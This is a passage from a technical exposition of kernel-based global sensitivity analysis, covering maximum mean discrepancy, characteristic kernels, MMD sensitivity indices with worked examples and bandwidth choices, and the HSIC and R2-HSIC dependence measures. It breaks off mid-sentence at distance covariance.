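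| Distributions | Linear kernel | Quadratic kernel | Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.177 |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) | 0 | 9 | 0.094 |
| N(0, 1) and a coin giving −1 or +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

Squared MMDs from different kernels are on different scales, so the 9 and the 0.094 in the second row do not show which kernel separates the two normals better. With the Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD cannot exceed 2, because every similarity lies between 0 and 1, while the quadratic kernel has no such limit. The choice of kernel also affects the ranking of differences that both kernels detect. The quadratic kernel ranks the change of variance above the change of mean, and the Gaussian kernel reverses that order.

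### The Fourier view

The Gaussian kernel is translation-invariant, which means that it depends only on the difference a − b. For such kernels there is an exact description of how much each kind of difference between P and Q counts. It starts from the cosine kernel cos(ω(a − b)), where ω is a fixed frequency. A standard identity splits it into two features:

cos(ω(a − b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) + sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

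The squared MMD for this kernel is the squared difference between the averages of cos(ωa) and cos(ωb), plus the same for the sines. The characteristic function of P combines its cosine and sine averages into one complex number, C_P(ω) = E cos(ωa) + i E sin(ωa), so the squared MMD is |C_P(ω) − C_Q(ω)|².

A theorem of Bochner states that every continuous translation-invariant kernel is a mixture of cosine kernels with non-negative weights. The squared MMD is then the same mixture of squared differences,

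MMD² = ∫ |C_P(ω) − C_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω)

where Λ gives the weight of each frequency. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) derive this formula in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*. For the Gaussian kernel, Λ is itself a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. Low frequencies correspond to broad differences, such as a shift or a change of spread, and high frequencies to fine detail. A wide bandwidth puts nearly all the weight on the broad differences.

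The two normals have characteristic functions exp(−ω²/2) and exp(−2ω²). Averaging their squared difference over ω drawn from N(0, 1) gives 1/√3 + 1/√9 − 2/√6 ≈ 0.094, which matches the earlier value.

A translation-invariant kernel weights the frequencies of the output distribution, not particular output values, so a given change in the distribution counts the same around 20 minutes as around 200. An analyst who cares mostly about long delays needs a different kernel, such as h(a)k(a, b)h(b), where h is larger for long trips.

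Sriperumbudur and colleagues also describe the MMD as a distance between blurred densities. If independent noise is added to the draws from P and from Q, then for many kernels, including the Gaussian, the squared MMD is proportional to the integrated squared difference between the densities of the two noisy quantities. With the Gaussian kernel, the noise is normal with variance σ²/2. The noise blurs out detail much finer than the bandwidth. It also gives a density to distributions that have none, like the coin, which is why the MMD works for them.

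### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The linear and quadratic kernels are not characteristic, as the coin example shows. No single cosine kernel is characteristic either. For example, with the kernel cos(a − b), the MMD between an output that always equals 0 and one that always equals 2π is zero.

Gretton and colleagues prove that the MMD distinguishes any two different distributions on a bounded, closed range if the kernel is universal, meaning that functions in its RKHS can approximate every continuous function on that range as closely as desired. The Gaussian kernel is universal. Fukumizu and others had already shown that the MMD with a Gaussian kernel distinguishes all distributions on the whole real line.

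Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a test that is easier to apply. A bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel is characteristic if and only if its weights Λ are nonzero somewhere in every interval of frequencies (in several dimensions, every open region). If this holds and the MMD is zero, then by the formula above the two characteristic functions agree everywhere, and distributions with the same characteristic function are identical. If some interval has no weight, one can take a heavy-tailed density and add a small ripple made only of frequencies from that interval. This gives a different density, but the MMD between the two is zero. Sriperumbudur and colleagues construct such a pair for the sinc kernel, sin(σ(a − b))/(a − b), which gives no weight to frequencies above σ.

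The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are characteristic, and so is every continuous translation-invariant kernel that is exactly zero beyond some distance. The triangular kernel max(0, 1 − |a − b|) is one example, even though it has zero weight at some isolated frequencies. Adding any other continuous translation-invariant kernel to a characteristic one gives another characteristic kernel.

MMD can compare model outputs that are not numbers, because its formula requires only a kernel, and researchers have designed kernels for text and graphs. Larsen and Alexanderian note that less is known about which kernels are characteristic on spaces of functions, but they cite a proof by Ziegel and others that the Gaussian kernel is characteristic on every separable Hilbert space. This result covers many outputs that are curves over time or maps.

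### Detecting a difference from a sample

We can estimate the squared MMD from two samples by replacing each expected value in the formula with an average over pairs of draws, leaving out the pairs that match a draw with itself. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* gives this estimate, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) still uses it. The estimate is correct on average, but it varies from sample to sample and can even be negative.

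A formula in Gretton and colleagues gives the size of the fluctuations. If both samples have m draws from N(0, 1) and the bandwidth is 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.77/m. With 10 draws each this is 0.08, almost as large as the squared MMD of 0.094 between N(0, 1) and N(0, 4). An analyst could easily miss that the second distribution has twice the standard deviation of the first. With 100 draws each, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 0.008 and the difference is obvious.

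Other differences are much harder to find. Sriperumbudur and colleagues multiply a density by 1 + α sin(ωx), which adds a ripple that becomes finer as ω grows. In their simulations with 1,000 draws, the estimated MMD decays towards zero as the frequency rises, even with characteristic kernels. For a standard normal density with α = 1/2 and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the exact values are simple to calculate:

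| Ripple frequency ω | Total variation distance | Squared MMD | Draws per sample at which the noise equals the squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.018 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.000017 | 44,000 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The total variation distance, which Borgonovo's index uses, stays the same while the MMD falls almost to zero. The MMD is never exactly zero because the kernel is characteristic, but no feasible sample would be large enough to detect the ripple at ω = 10. This hardly matters for most models, because few decisions depend on a ripple much finer than the bandwidth. It would matter if the bandwidth were wide enough to blur two separate clusters of outputs into one.

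No other test avoids this problem entirely. Gretton and colleagues prove this by drawing 10,000 values from a continuous distribution P and letting Q pick one of those values at random each time. P and Q are very different, since Q has only 10,000 possible values. But 100 draws from Q will all be distinct about 61% of the time, and they are then indistinguishable from 100 draws from P. To guarantee that a test will detect a difference at a fixed sample size, we need some assumption about how the distributions differ.

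The MMD can nevertheless do well on real data with few observations. In one of the paper's experiments, the task was to tell healthy tissue from tumours. Each sample held 25 tissue specimens, far too few to estimate a density over the 12,600 gene-activity measurements taken from each specimen. The most accurate MMD test, which estimated its threshold from the data, missed the difference in 0.8% of repetitions. A multivariate t-test, which compares only means, missed it every time. So did two other MMD tests, because their thresholds had to be valid for any pair of distributions and were therefore too high for samples of 25.

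## MMD sensitivity indices and the choice of output kernel

An MMD sensitivity index uses the general recipe with the squared MMD as the distance between output distributions. Before normalisation it is

M_i = E[ MMD²(P_Y, P_{Y|X_i}) ]

where the average is over the values of X_i. Da Veiga proposed this index in 2016, and Barr and Rabitz (2022), in *Kernel-based Global Sensitivity Analysis Obtained from a Single Data Set*, study it under the name β^k-indicator. The kernel acts only on the output, so the inputs can be numbers, categories or anything else that an analyst can hold fixed.

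The three terms of the squared MMD reduce to two. Draws from P_{Y|X_i}, averaged over all values of X_i, are simply draws from P_Y. On average, then, the similarity between the two distributions equals the similarity within P_Y, and

M_i = E k(Y, Y^i) − E k(Y, Y′)

Here Y and Y′ are the outputs of two independent runs, and Y^i is the output of a run that keeps X_i from the first run and redraws the other inputs. M_i is therefore how much more similar two outputs are, on average, when their runs share X_i. The pick-freeze estimators covered later use this form directly.

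### A sum of Sobol numerators

Every kernel is an inner product of features, so we can write k(a, b) as the sum of φ_r(a)φ_r(b) over r. The squared MMD between two distributions is then the sum of the squared differences between their average features. For P_Y and P_{Y|X_i}, the r-th difference is E(φ_r(Y)) − E(φ_r(Y)|X_i). As with the Sobol numerator, the average of the squared difference is a variance, so

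M_i = Σ_r Var E(φ_r(Y)|X_i)

Each term is the numerator of a first-order Sobol index for a transformed output φ_r(Y). M_i is therefore zero only if fixing X_i leaves the mean of every φ_r(Y) unchanged. If the kernel is characteristic, this means that Y is independent of X_i.

The quadratic kernel (1 + ab)² has only three features, 1, √2 Y and Y², so we can write out the whole sum for the product example, Y = X_1 X_2. Given X_1, the mean of √2 Y is always 0, and the mean of Y² is either 1 or 9, so its variance is 16. Given X_2, the mean of √2 Y is 2√2 X_2, which has variance 8, and the mean of Y² is always 5. Hence M_1 = 16 and M_2 = 8, so X_1 now ranks first even though its first-order Sobol index is zero.

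Da Veiga takes the features from Mercer's theorem, which covers continuous kernels on a closed and bounded range of outputs, and leaves other cases for future work. The restriction does not seem to matter here, because any countable orthonormal basis of the RKHS gives suitable features, and the Gaussian kernel's RKHS has one on the whole real line.

### The decomposition

The expansion also shows why these indices have an ANOVA decomposition when the inputs are independent. Each φ_r(Y) is a function of the inputs, so Hoeffding's decomposition splits its variance into one non-negative part per group of inputs. Adding up the parts over all features gives one non-negative part per group for the kernel as a whole. The total that they divide is

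G = Σ_r Var φ_r(Y) = E k(Y, Y) − E k(Y, Y′)

which Da Veiga calls the generalised variance. Its first term is the average similarity of an output to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. For the quadratic kernel and the product example, G is 52 − 26 = 26, which splits as follows:

| Feature | X_1 alone | X_2 alone | Interaction | Variance of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 Y | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
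| Y² | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Sum | 16 | 8 | 2 | 26 |

An analyst does not need the features to compute the parts. The part of a group A follows from the same alternating sum as for Sobol indices, with M_B in place of Var E(Y|X_B):

G_A = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) M_B

The sum runs over the groups B contained in A. Dividing G_A by G gives the MMD index of the group, and the indices of all groups add up to 1. The total MMD index of X_i, defined as in the Sobol case, equals 1 − M_−i / G, where M_−i is the value of M for all the inputs except X_i. If the inputs are dependent, the terms G_A can be negative. In that case, Da Veiga uses Shapley effects built from the same M_B.

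Da Veiga calls this the first such decomposition for any index other than Sobol's. However, *Sensitivity analysis based on Cramér von Mises distance* (2015) had already applied Hoeffding's decomposition to indicator functions of the output, which equal 1 if Y is at most some threshold t and 0 otherwise, and combined the results over all thresholds.

With the linear kernel k(a, b) = ab, the only feature is Y itself. M_i is then Var E(Y|X_i), G is Var Y, and the MMD indices are the Sobol indices. If the output is a vector and the kernel is the inner product, M_i is the sum of the Sobol numerators of the vector's components, as Da Veiga found in the earlier paper on dependence measures. A component recorded in small units, and so with large numbers, can dominate this sum.

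### The product example with a Gaussian kernel

We can now use a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 2. The four outputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 lie 2, 4 or 6 apart, and the kernel gives these distances similarities of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The indices need three averages:

- Two independent runs give the same output with probability 1/4 and outputs 2, 4 and 6 apart with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8. Their average similarity is 0.513, so G = 1 − 0.513 = 0.487.
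- Two runs with the same X_1 agree half the time. Otherwise, they are 2 apart if X_1 is 1 and 6 apart if it is 3. The average similarity is 0.654.
- Two runs with the same X_2 agree half the time and are otherwise 2 apart, for an average similarity of 0.803.

The first-order index of X_1 is (0.654 − 0.513)/0.487 = 0.29, that of X_2 is (0.803 − 0.513)/0.487 = 0.60, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.11. The total indices are 0.40 for X_1 and 0.71 for X_2.

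X_1 has a main effect with this kernel because it sets the spread of the output. Its index would still be 0.29 if X_2 were a hidden coin toss inside the model, whereas every Sobol index of X_1 computed from the mean output would then be zero.

### What a share of generalised variance means

A first-order Sobol index of 0.29 tells an engineer that learning the input would remove 29% of the output variance on average. For a kernel index, we can get a similar reading by defining the dissimilarity of two outputs as

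D(a, b) = ½ k(a, a) + ½ k(b, b) − k(a, b)

The dissimilarity of two outputs a and b is half the squared distance between their bumps. For a Gaussian kernel it is 1 − k(a, b), which is 0.39 for outputs one bandwidth apart, 0.86 for two bandwidths and 0.99 for three. The average dissimilarity of two independent runs is G. The first-order index of X_i is the fraction by which this average falls when the two runs share the same value of X_i. The total index is the average dissimilarity of two runs that differ only in X_i, as a fraction of G.

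In the example, X_1's index of 0.29 means that runs with the same X_1 are on average 29% less dissimilar than independent runs. Its total index of 0.40 means that redrawing X_1 alone produces on average 40% of the dissimilarity produced by redrawing all the inputs. Freezing X_1 at a randomly chosen value therefore gives the same expected dissimilarity from the full model. This parallels Sobol′'s result on freezing, with dissimilarity in place of squared error.

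With the linear kernel, dissimilarity is half the squared difference, so the analyst can convert a Sobol share back into squared minutes or squared metres. A share from a Gaussian kernel has no such unit, and it depends on the bandwidth, which determines how different two outputs must be to count as dissimilar. Barr and Rabitz point out that the index lies between 0 and 1 for every kernel and never decreases as the analyst fixes more inputs. These properties make a single set of indices easy to read, but they do not make a 0.3 from one kernel comparable with a 0.3 from another.

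### From wide to narrow bandwidths

The bandwidth σ is the main free choice in a Gaussian MMD index. If σ is much larger than the differences between outputs, the dissimilarity 1 − exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²) is close to (a − b)²/2σ². The factor 1/σ² appears in both M_i and G and cancels, so the indices approach the Sobol indices. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for the MMD itself, showing that σ² times the squared MMD between two distributions with finite fourth moments tends to the squared difference of their means as σ → ∞.

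At the other extreme, the dissimilarity of any two distinct outputs is close to 1. Outputs of −3 and −1 then count as no more alike than −3 and 3. For the product example, the indices change with the bandwidth as follows:

| Bandwidth | First-order index of X_1 | First-order index of X_2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
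| 4 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Infinite (Sobol) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every finite bandwidth, so the index of X_1 is never exactly zero. But at a bandwidth of 10, about four and a half standard deviations of the output, the index is only 0.02, which an analyst with a modest sample could easily mistake for noise.

The narrow limit is worse for a continuous output. The outputs of two runs almost never lie within a tiny bandwidth of each other, even if the runs share one input, so their dissimilarity stays near 1 and the first-order indices all fall to zero. Two runs reliably agree only when they share every influential input, so nearly all the generalised variance is attributed to the interaction of all these inputs.

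For example, let Y be the sum of two independent standard normal inputs. The Sobol indices are 0.5 each, with no interaction because the model is additive. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10, the first-order MMD indices are 0.49 each and the interaction is 0.01. With a bandwidth of 1.35, they are 0.30 each and the interaction is 0.41. With a bandwidth of 0.1, they are 0.02 each and the interaction is 0.96.

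### Interactions in an additive model

The interaction in the last example arises because most features of a sum are not additive in the inputs. Y² contains the product of the two inputs even though Y does not. With a characteristic kernel, the total index of an influential input exceeds its first-order index in every deterministic model with independent inputs, unless that input is the only influential one.

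To see why, suppose that the two indices of X_i were equal. A characteristic kernel distinguishes all distributions, so the indicator of every event about Y, such as "Y is above 30", would have to be a function of X_i plus a function of the other inputs. If both functions vary, their sum takes at least three values, but an indicator takes only two (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Each event must therefore depend on X_i alone or on the other inputs alone. If there were an event of each kind, the event that both happen would depend on X_i and on the other inputs, which is a contradiction.

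If the Sobol interactions are zero, an engineer can conclude that the model is additive and replace it with a sum of one-input functions. MMD indices are less useful here, because an additive model can have a positive MMD interaction. Da Veiga's MMD indices for the Ishigami function have large gaps between first-order and total for every influential input, including one whose first-order and total Sobol indices are equal.

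### The median heuristic

The usual default is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of sampled outputs. Da Veiga uses it, and Barr and Rabitz list it along with a second rule, which sets σ to the square root of the sum of the output variances. For a single normally distributed output, the two rules give nearly the same σ, because the median distance is 0.95 standard deviations.

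In the product example, the median distance between the outputs of two runs is 2, the bandwidth used above. This median includes the quarter of pairs whose outputs are identical. Excluding them raises the median to 3 and gives indices of 0.19, 0.70 and 0.11. The standard-deviation rule gives σ = 2.24 and indices of 0.27, 0.63 and 0.10. The differences are modest, and X_2 ranks first each time.

The median heuristic can also fail. If a flood model returns exactly zero damage in more than 71% of its runs, over half of all pairs of outputs are identical, so the median distance is zero and the kernel is undefined. If the outputs form two equal, well-separated clusters, about half of the pairs lie within a cluster and half across clusters, so the sample median can be either a within-cluster or a between-cluster distance.

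No general theorem shows that the median bandwidth is a good choice, and tests that use the MMD to detect differences suggest it is often too wide. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) used samples of 150 to test whether two normal distributions in two dimensions were further apart than a reference pair. The test succeeded in 33% of trials at the median bandwidth, 90% at 0.3 times the median and 4% at twice the median.

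Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, studied much larger outputs, namely embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from music, a sound clip or an image. They altered samples of 780 embeddings in known ways and checked whether an MMD test detected the change. At the median bandwidth, the test detected a shift of the mean in all 20 runs, but a rotation in at most 4 of 20. A rotation changes how the numbers vary together but keeps the mean and the total variance.

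For music and sound, setting σ² to 0.05 to 0.1 times the median squared distance raised the detection rate for rotations to at least 18 of 20. At 0.01 times the median squared distance, the test no longer detected the mean shift. For images, no single Gaussian bandwidth did better than 26 of 50, although with 10,000 samples the median bandwidth detected the rotation every time.

This matters for sensitivity analysis when the output is a curve, a map or an embedding, because an input that only changes how its parts vary together may get an index near zero from the default kernel. The evidence is indirect, though, because the best bandwidth for detecting a difference may be a poor one for ranking inputs. For example, an engineer who can tolerate differences of 5 degrees has good reason to choose a bandwidth of about 5 degrees, whatever its statistical power.

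Barr and Rabitz write that sensitivity analysis has no prescriptive procedure for choosing the kernel in advance, and Da Veiga leaves the choice of kernel parameters to future work. Computing the indices at several bandwidths is a sensible precaution, and it requires no extra model runs because the analyst applies each kernel to the same stored outputs. If the ranking changes with the bandwidth, as it nearly does at the top of the table above, the inputs affect different aspects of the output.

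### A kernel with no bandwidth

Another option is the distance kernel, also called the energy kernel, which has dissimilarity ½|a − b|. For a single output it is k(a, b) = ½(|a| + |b| − |a − b|), and the first-order index becomes

1 − E|Y − Y^i| / E|Y − Y′|

The distance kernel is characteristic for distributions with a finite mean, and it has no bandwidth to set. In the product example, independent runs differ by 2.5 on average, runs with the same X_1 by 2 and runs with the same X_2 by 1. The indices are therefore 0.2 for X_1, 0.6 for X_2 and 0.2 for their interaction. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compared the distance and Gaussian kernels on a different task, evaluating generative models. The Gaussian bandwidth needed careful tuning for each dataset, and the distance kernel performed similarly without tuning.

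Deb, Ghosal and Sen (2020), in *Measuring Association on Topological Spaces Using Kernels and Geometric Graphs*, arrived at the same ratio as a general measure of association between two variables. They prove that it is 0 only if the variables are independent and 1 only if the second is a function of the first. They also note that the proof fails for squared distances. With squared distances, the ratio is the first-order Sobol index.

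### Outliers

Because the Gaussian dissimilarity never exceeds 1, an extreme output counts no more than one that is merely far away. We can test this on the earlier delivery estimate, which is the sum of a daily adjustment of ±1 minute and a rare adjustment of ±10 minutes on one day in 100. The median distance between two estimates is 2 minutes. The table gives first-order indices for this model, and again after raising the rare adjustment to ±1,000 minutes:

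| Index | Daily, when rare is ±10 | Rare, ±10 | Daily, when rare is ±1,000 | Rare, ±1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Distance kernel | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 2 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The Gaussian index cannot distinguish a ten-minute disruption from one of almost 17 hours. That suits a dispatcher planning an ordinary day, but not someone responsible for the worst days. An outlier in a sensitivity analysis is often an outcome that the model predicts, so there is no general reason to give it less weight.

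The protection also depends on a moderate bandwidth. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* shows how quickly it can disappear as the bandwidth grows in a related task, fitting a skewed distribution to data by minimising a Gaussian MMD. In its experiment, 5% of the data were spurious values of 50. With samples of 1,000 and a bandwidth of 0.3, the interval for the skewness parameter contained the true value in 90% of datasets. With a bandwidth of 0.5, or one chosen by the median heuristic, it never did.

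### Changing the scale of the output

Da Veiga notes that linear transformations of the output are the only ones that leave Sobol indices unchanged, whereas every index built on an f-divergence, such as Borgonovo's, is invariant under any smooth invertible transformation.

With a fixed-bandwidth Gaussian kernel, MMD indices depend on the units of the output. In the product example, if the outputs are in hours and we convert them to minutes but leave the bandwidth at 2, each index becomes one third. The median heuristic removes this dependence because it scales the bandwidth with the outputs, but the indices can still change if we take the logarithm of the outputs. A Gaussian kernel on ln Y is itself a kernel on Y that measures similarity by the ratio of two outputs instead of their difference, so choosing the output scale is part of choosing the kernel.

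Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, gives an example where this matters a great deal, the model Y = exp(X_1 + 2X_2) with independent standard normal inputs. Most of the variance of Y comes from the interaction between X_1 and X_2, but log Y is additive, so it has no Sobol interaction.

| Index | X_1 | X_2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, on Y | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
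| Sobol, on ln Y | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Gaussian MMD, on ln Y, median bandwidth | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Cramér–von Mises, on Y or ln Y | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Plischke found that the estimates of the Sobol indices converged on the logarithmic scale but not on the original one. The converged values are indices for ln Y, however, and cannot be converted into indices for Y. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* that an analyst gets the full benefit of transforming the output only with an index that the transformation leaves unchanged.

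For a single output, the Cramér–von Mises index does not change under an increasing transformation, because the transformation moves the thresholds and the outputs together. It is also an MMD index, with a kernel that depends on the distribution of Y. For a continuous output, it equals the distance-kernel index computed on the ranks of the outputs instead of their values. This is the one-output case of a rank version that Deb and colleagues propose and expect to be more robust to outliers. But ranks discard the size of a delay, so an input that turns a long delay into a disastrous one may get a very low index.

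### Class labels

If the output is a label, such as the class that an image model predicts, there is no mean to compute. The exact-match kernel, which scores 1 for identical labels and 0 for different ones, solves this. Its features are the indicators of the classes, so the expansion gives

S_i = Σ_c Var P(Y = c|X_i) / Σ_c P(Y = c)(1 − P(Y = c))

where c runs over the classes. Each term of the numerator is the Sobol numerator for the yes-or-no output "the label is c", and the denominator adds up the corresponding variances. Da Veiga shows that two variance-based approaches lead to this same index. One computes a Sobol index for each class against all the others and averages them with weights proportional to their variances. The other codes the label as a list of zeros and ones and adds up the Sobol numerators over the list.

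Suppose the journey planner reported only "short", "normal" or "long" instead of 20, 30 or 40 minutes. Two independent trips have different labels with probability 5/8. If they share the vehicle, the probability falls to 1/4, so the vehicle's index is 0.6. If they share the traffic, it falls to 1/2, so the traffic's index is 0.2. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.2. For the times in minutes, the Sobol indices were 0 for the vehicle, 0.5 for the traffic and 0.5 for the interaction, so the ranking has reversed.

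An analyst can also turn a numerical output into labels to focus on certain outcomes. For a traveller who only wants to know whether the trip will take more than 35 minutes, the vehicle, the traffic and their interaction each have an index of one third. With only two labels, every kernel that distinguishes them gives the same indices, because the one nonzero dissimilarity cancels from the ratio. So no kernel can give either switch of the staircase lamp a first-order effect.

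The exact-match kernel scores all mistakes alike, so changing an image's class from "lynx" to "cat" counts as much as changing it from "lynx" to "lorry". An analyst who wants to distinguish these changes needs a kernel that scores related classes as partly similar. Rare classes also contribute little, because a class with a probability of 1% adds less than 0.01 to the denominator. Da Veiga mentions a normalised version of the kernel that changes these weights.

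### Curves and random outputs

For other types of output, the analyst has to decide what makes two outputs similar. *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis of seismic fragility curves using kriging* (2022) applies MMD indices to fragility curves, which give the probability that a structure fails at each intensity of earthquake. It uses a Gaussian kernel in which the squared distance between two curves is the integral of their squared difference. With this kernel, a steep curve may count as very different from a copy shifted slightly along the intensity axis. For time series, Da Veiga suggests the global alignment kernel, which compares two series over all the ways of stretching one to match the other, and so puts more weight on their shape than on their timing.

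A kernel can also compare probability distributions, so it can be used to analyse a simulator whose output is random for fixed inputs. Da Veiga uses exp(−λ MMD²(P, Q)), where P and Q are the output distributions at two settings of the inputs and λ acts as the bandwidth. Zhu and Sudret advised choosing between the mean, the variance and a quantile before ranking the inputs of such a simulator. The distribution kernel accounts for all three at once, but the analyst must choose two bandwidths, one for comparing single outputs and one for comparing distributions, and run the simulator repeatedly at each setting to estimate P and Q.

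## HSIC: measuring dependence between an input and the output

The MMD index M_i compares runs of the model that share exactly the same value of X_i. Such runs are easy to get if X_i is a switch, but if it is continuous, such as a temperature, no two runs in an ordinary random sample share a value. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids the need for exact matches by adding a second kernel on the input, so that every pair of runs contributes and pairs with similar values of X_i count for more.

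HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of (X_i, Y), where both values come from the same run, and the product of their marginals, where they come from independent runs. These two distributions are identical exactly when X_i and Y are independent.

### The kernel formula

The MMD needs a kernel that scores how similar two pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) are. The usual choice multiplies an input kernel by an output kernel, k_X(x, x′) k_Y(y, y′). The three averages in the squared MMD then give

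HSIC(X_i, Y) = E[k_X(X_i, X_i′) k_Y(Y, Y′)] + E k_X(X_i, X_i′) · E k_Y(Y, Y′) − 2 E[ E(k_X(X_i, X_i′) | X_i) · E(k_Y(Y, Y′) | Y) ]

where (X_i, Y) and (X_i′, Y′) come from two independent runs. The first term is the average similarity within the joint distribution. In the second, all four values come from separate runs, so the average of the product splits into a product of averages. The third compares a pair from one run with a pair assembled from two others.

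For the journey planner, we use exact-match kernels on both the vehicle and the trip time. Two runs share the vehicle half the time, and when they do, their times match with probability 3/4, so the first term is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Two independent times match with probability 0.375, so the second term is 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875. The third term is −2 × 0.1875 = −0.375, because each vehicle matches a random one half the time. The HSIC of the vehicle is the sum of the three terms, 0.1875. The same calculation gives 0.0625 for the traffic and 0 for the date.

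If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when X_i and Y are independent. Fellmann, Blanchet-Scalliet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel-based Sensitivity Analysis for (excursion) sets* that this holds even when the product of the two kernels is not characteristic. The product kernel may fail to separate some pairs of distributions, but it always separates a joint distribution from the product of its marginals.

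### Covariances between features

Write ψ_s for the features of the input kernel and φ_r for those of the output kernel. Substituting them into the formula turns the three terms into the sums of (E ψ_s φ_r)², of (E ψ_s)²(E φ_r)² and of −2 E(ψ_s φ_r) E ψ_s E φ_r. Together they form a perfect square, so

HSIC(X_i, Y) = Σ_s Σ_r Cov(ψ_s(X_i), φ_r(Y))²

With linear kernels for both X_i and Y, the sum has one term, the squared covariance of X_i and Y, which can miss nonlinear dependence. For example, if X_i is standard normal and Y = X_i², the covariance is zero. Adding X_i² as an input feature detects the dependence, because the covariance of X_i² and Y is 2. With Gaussian kernels, as Sarazin describes them, HSIC adds up the squared covariances between every damped power of X_i and every damped power of Y.

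HSIC is named after the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The covariances form a matrix with one row per input feature and one column per output feature, usually infinite in both directions. HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of this matrix, which is its squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm.

### What the input kernel discounts

Another way to write HSIC shows what the input kernel does. Let D(x) = μ_{Y|x} − μ_Y be the shift in the mean embedding of the output when X_i takes the value x. Given their inputs, two runs are independent, so the average of k_Y(Y, Y′) is the inner product of two conditional mean embeddings. The three terms of HSIC then combine into

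HSIC(X_i, Y) = E[ k_X(X_i, X_i′) ⟨D(X_i), D(X_i′)⟩ ]

The MMD index, M_i = E⟨D(X_i), D(X_i)⟩, is the average squared length of the shift D(X_i). HSIC compares the shift at one value of X_i with the shifts at nearby values. If the output responds similarly to nearby values, the inner products of their shifts are positive and HSIC is large. If the response reverses within a distance that the input kernel treats as close, positive and negative inner products cancel, which makes HSIC smaller.

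So HSIC, unlike M_i, depends on the order and spacing of the input's values. If an engineer relabelled a dial's settings at random, every Sobol and MMD index would stay the same, but the dial's HSIC would probably drop.

HSIC gives less weight to dependence that varies rapidly with the input, and its Fourier form shows how much less. Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, write HSIC as a weighted squared distance between the joint characteristic function of (X_i, Y) and the product of the separate characteristic functions, with weights given by the spectra of the two kernels. For a Gaussian input kernel of bandwidth σ, the weight of frequency ω is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²/2). If the output follows a regular wave in X_i over a range of many bandwidths, a wave that repeats every four bandwidths gets about 40 times the weight of one with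 the same amplitude that repeats every two, while the MMD index is the same for both.

Gretton and colleagues describe the discount as a smoothness penalty. With it, the error of the estimated HSIC, like that of the MMD, shrinks with sample size at a rate that does not depend on the dimensions of the input and output. The discount suits the many simulators that respond smoothly to their inputs, but it is a drawback when the input is something like a phase angle, where a small error can reverse the result.

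### R2-HSIC

A raw HSIC value has no natural scale. Doubling either kernel doubles it, and it has no universal upper bound. Da Veiga therefore normalised it like a correlation:

R²_i = HSIC(X_i, Y) / √( HSIC(X_i, X_i) · HSIC(Y, Y) )

The score, now known as R2-HSIC, lies between 0 and 1. (Da Veiga's original index is its square root, so an old 0.64 corresponds to a 0.41 here.)

For the product example, Y = X_1 X_2, take exact-match kernels on the inputs and the Gaussian output kernel of bandwidth 2 used earlier:

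| Input | HSIC with Y | R2-HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.071 | 0.41 |
| X_2 | 0.145 | 0.84 |
| X_1 and X_2 together | 0.122 | 0.82 |

The single-input scores add up to 1.26. Unlike Sobol indices, R2-HSIC scores need not sum to 1, according to OpenTURNS's *Sensitivity analysis using Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC)*, a documentation page for an open-source uncertainty library. Each score measures how closely the pattern of similarities in one input matches the pattern in the output, and several inputs can each match it fairly well.

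In the last row, the two inputs together determine Y completely, yet they score less than X_2 alone. Larsen and Alexanderian object to R2-HSIC because its denominator changes with the input, so scores for different inputs aren't comparable and a group can score less than one of its members. In this example the raw HSIC also falls, from 0.145 to 0.122, so the changing denominator only partly explains the lower score.

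Fellmann and colleagues mention another normalisation, which divides each input's HSIC by the sum of the HSICs of all single inputs. The scores then always add up to 1, but that sum leaves out every interaction.

### Distance covariance

R2-HSIC copies the form of the distance correlation, which statisticians developed separately. It rests on the distance covariance of Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), whose square is

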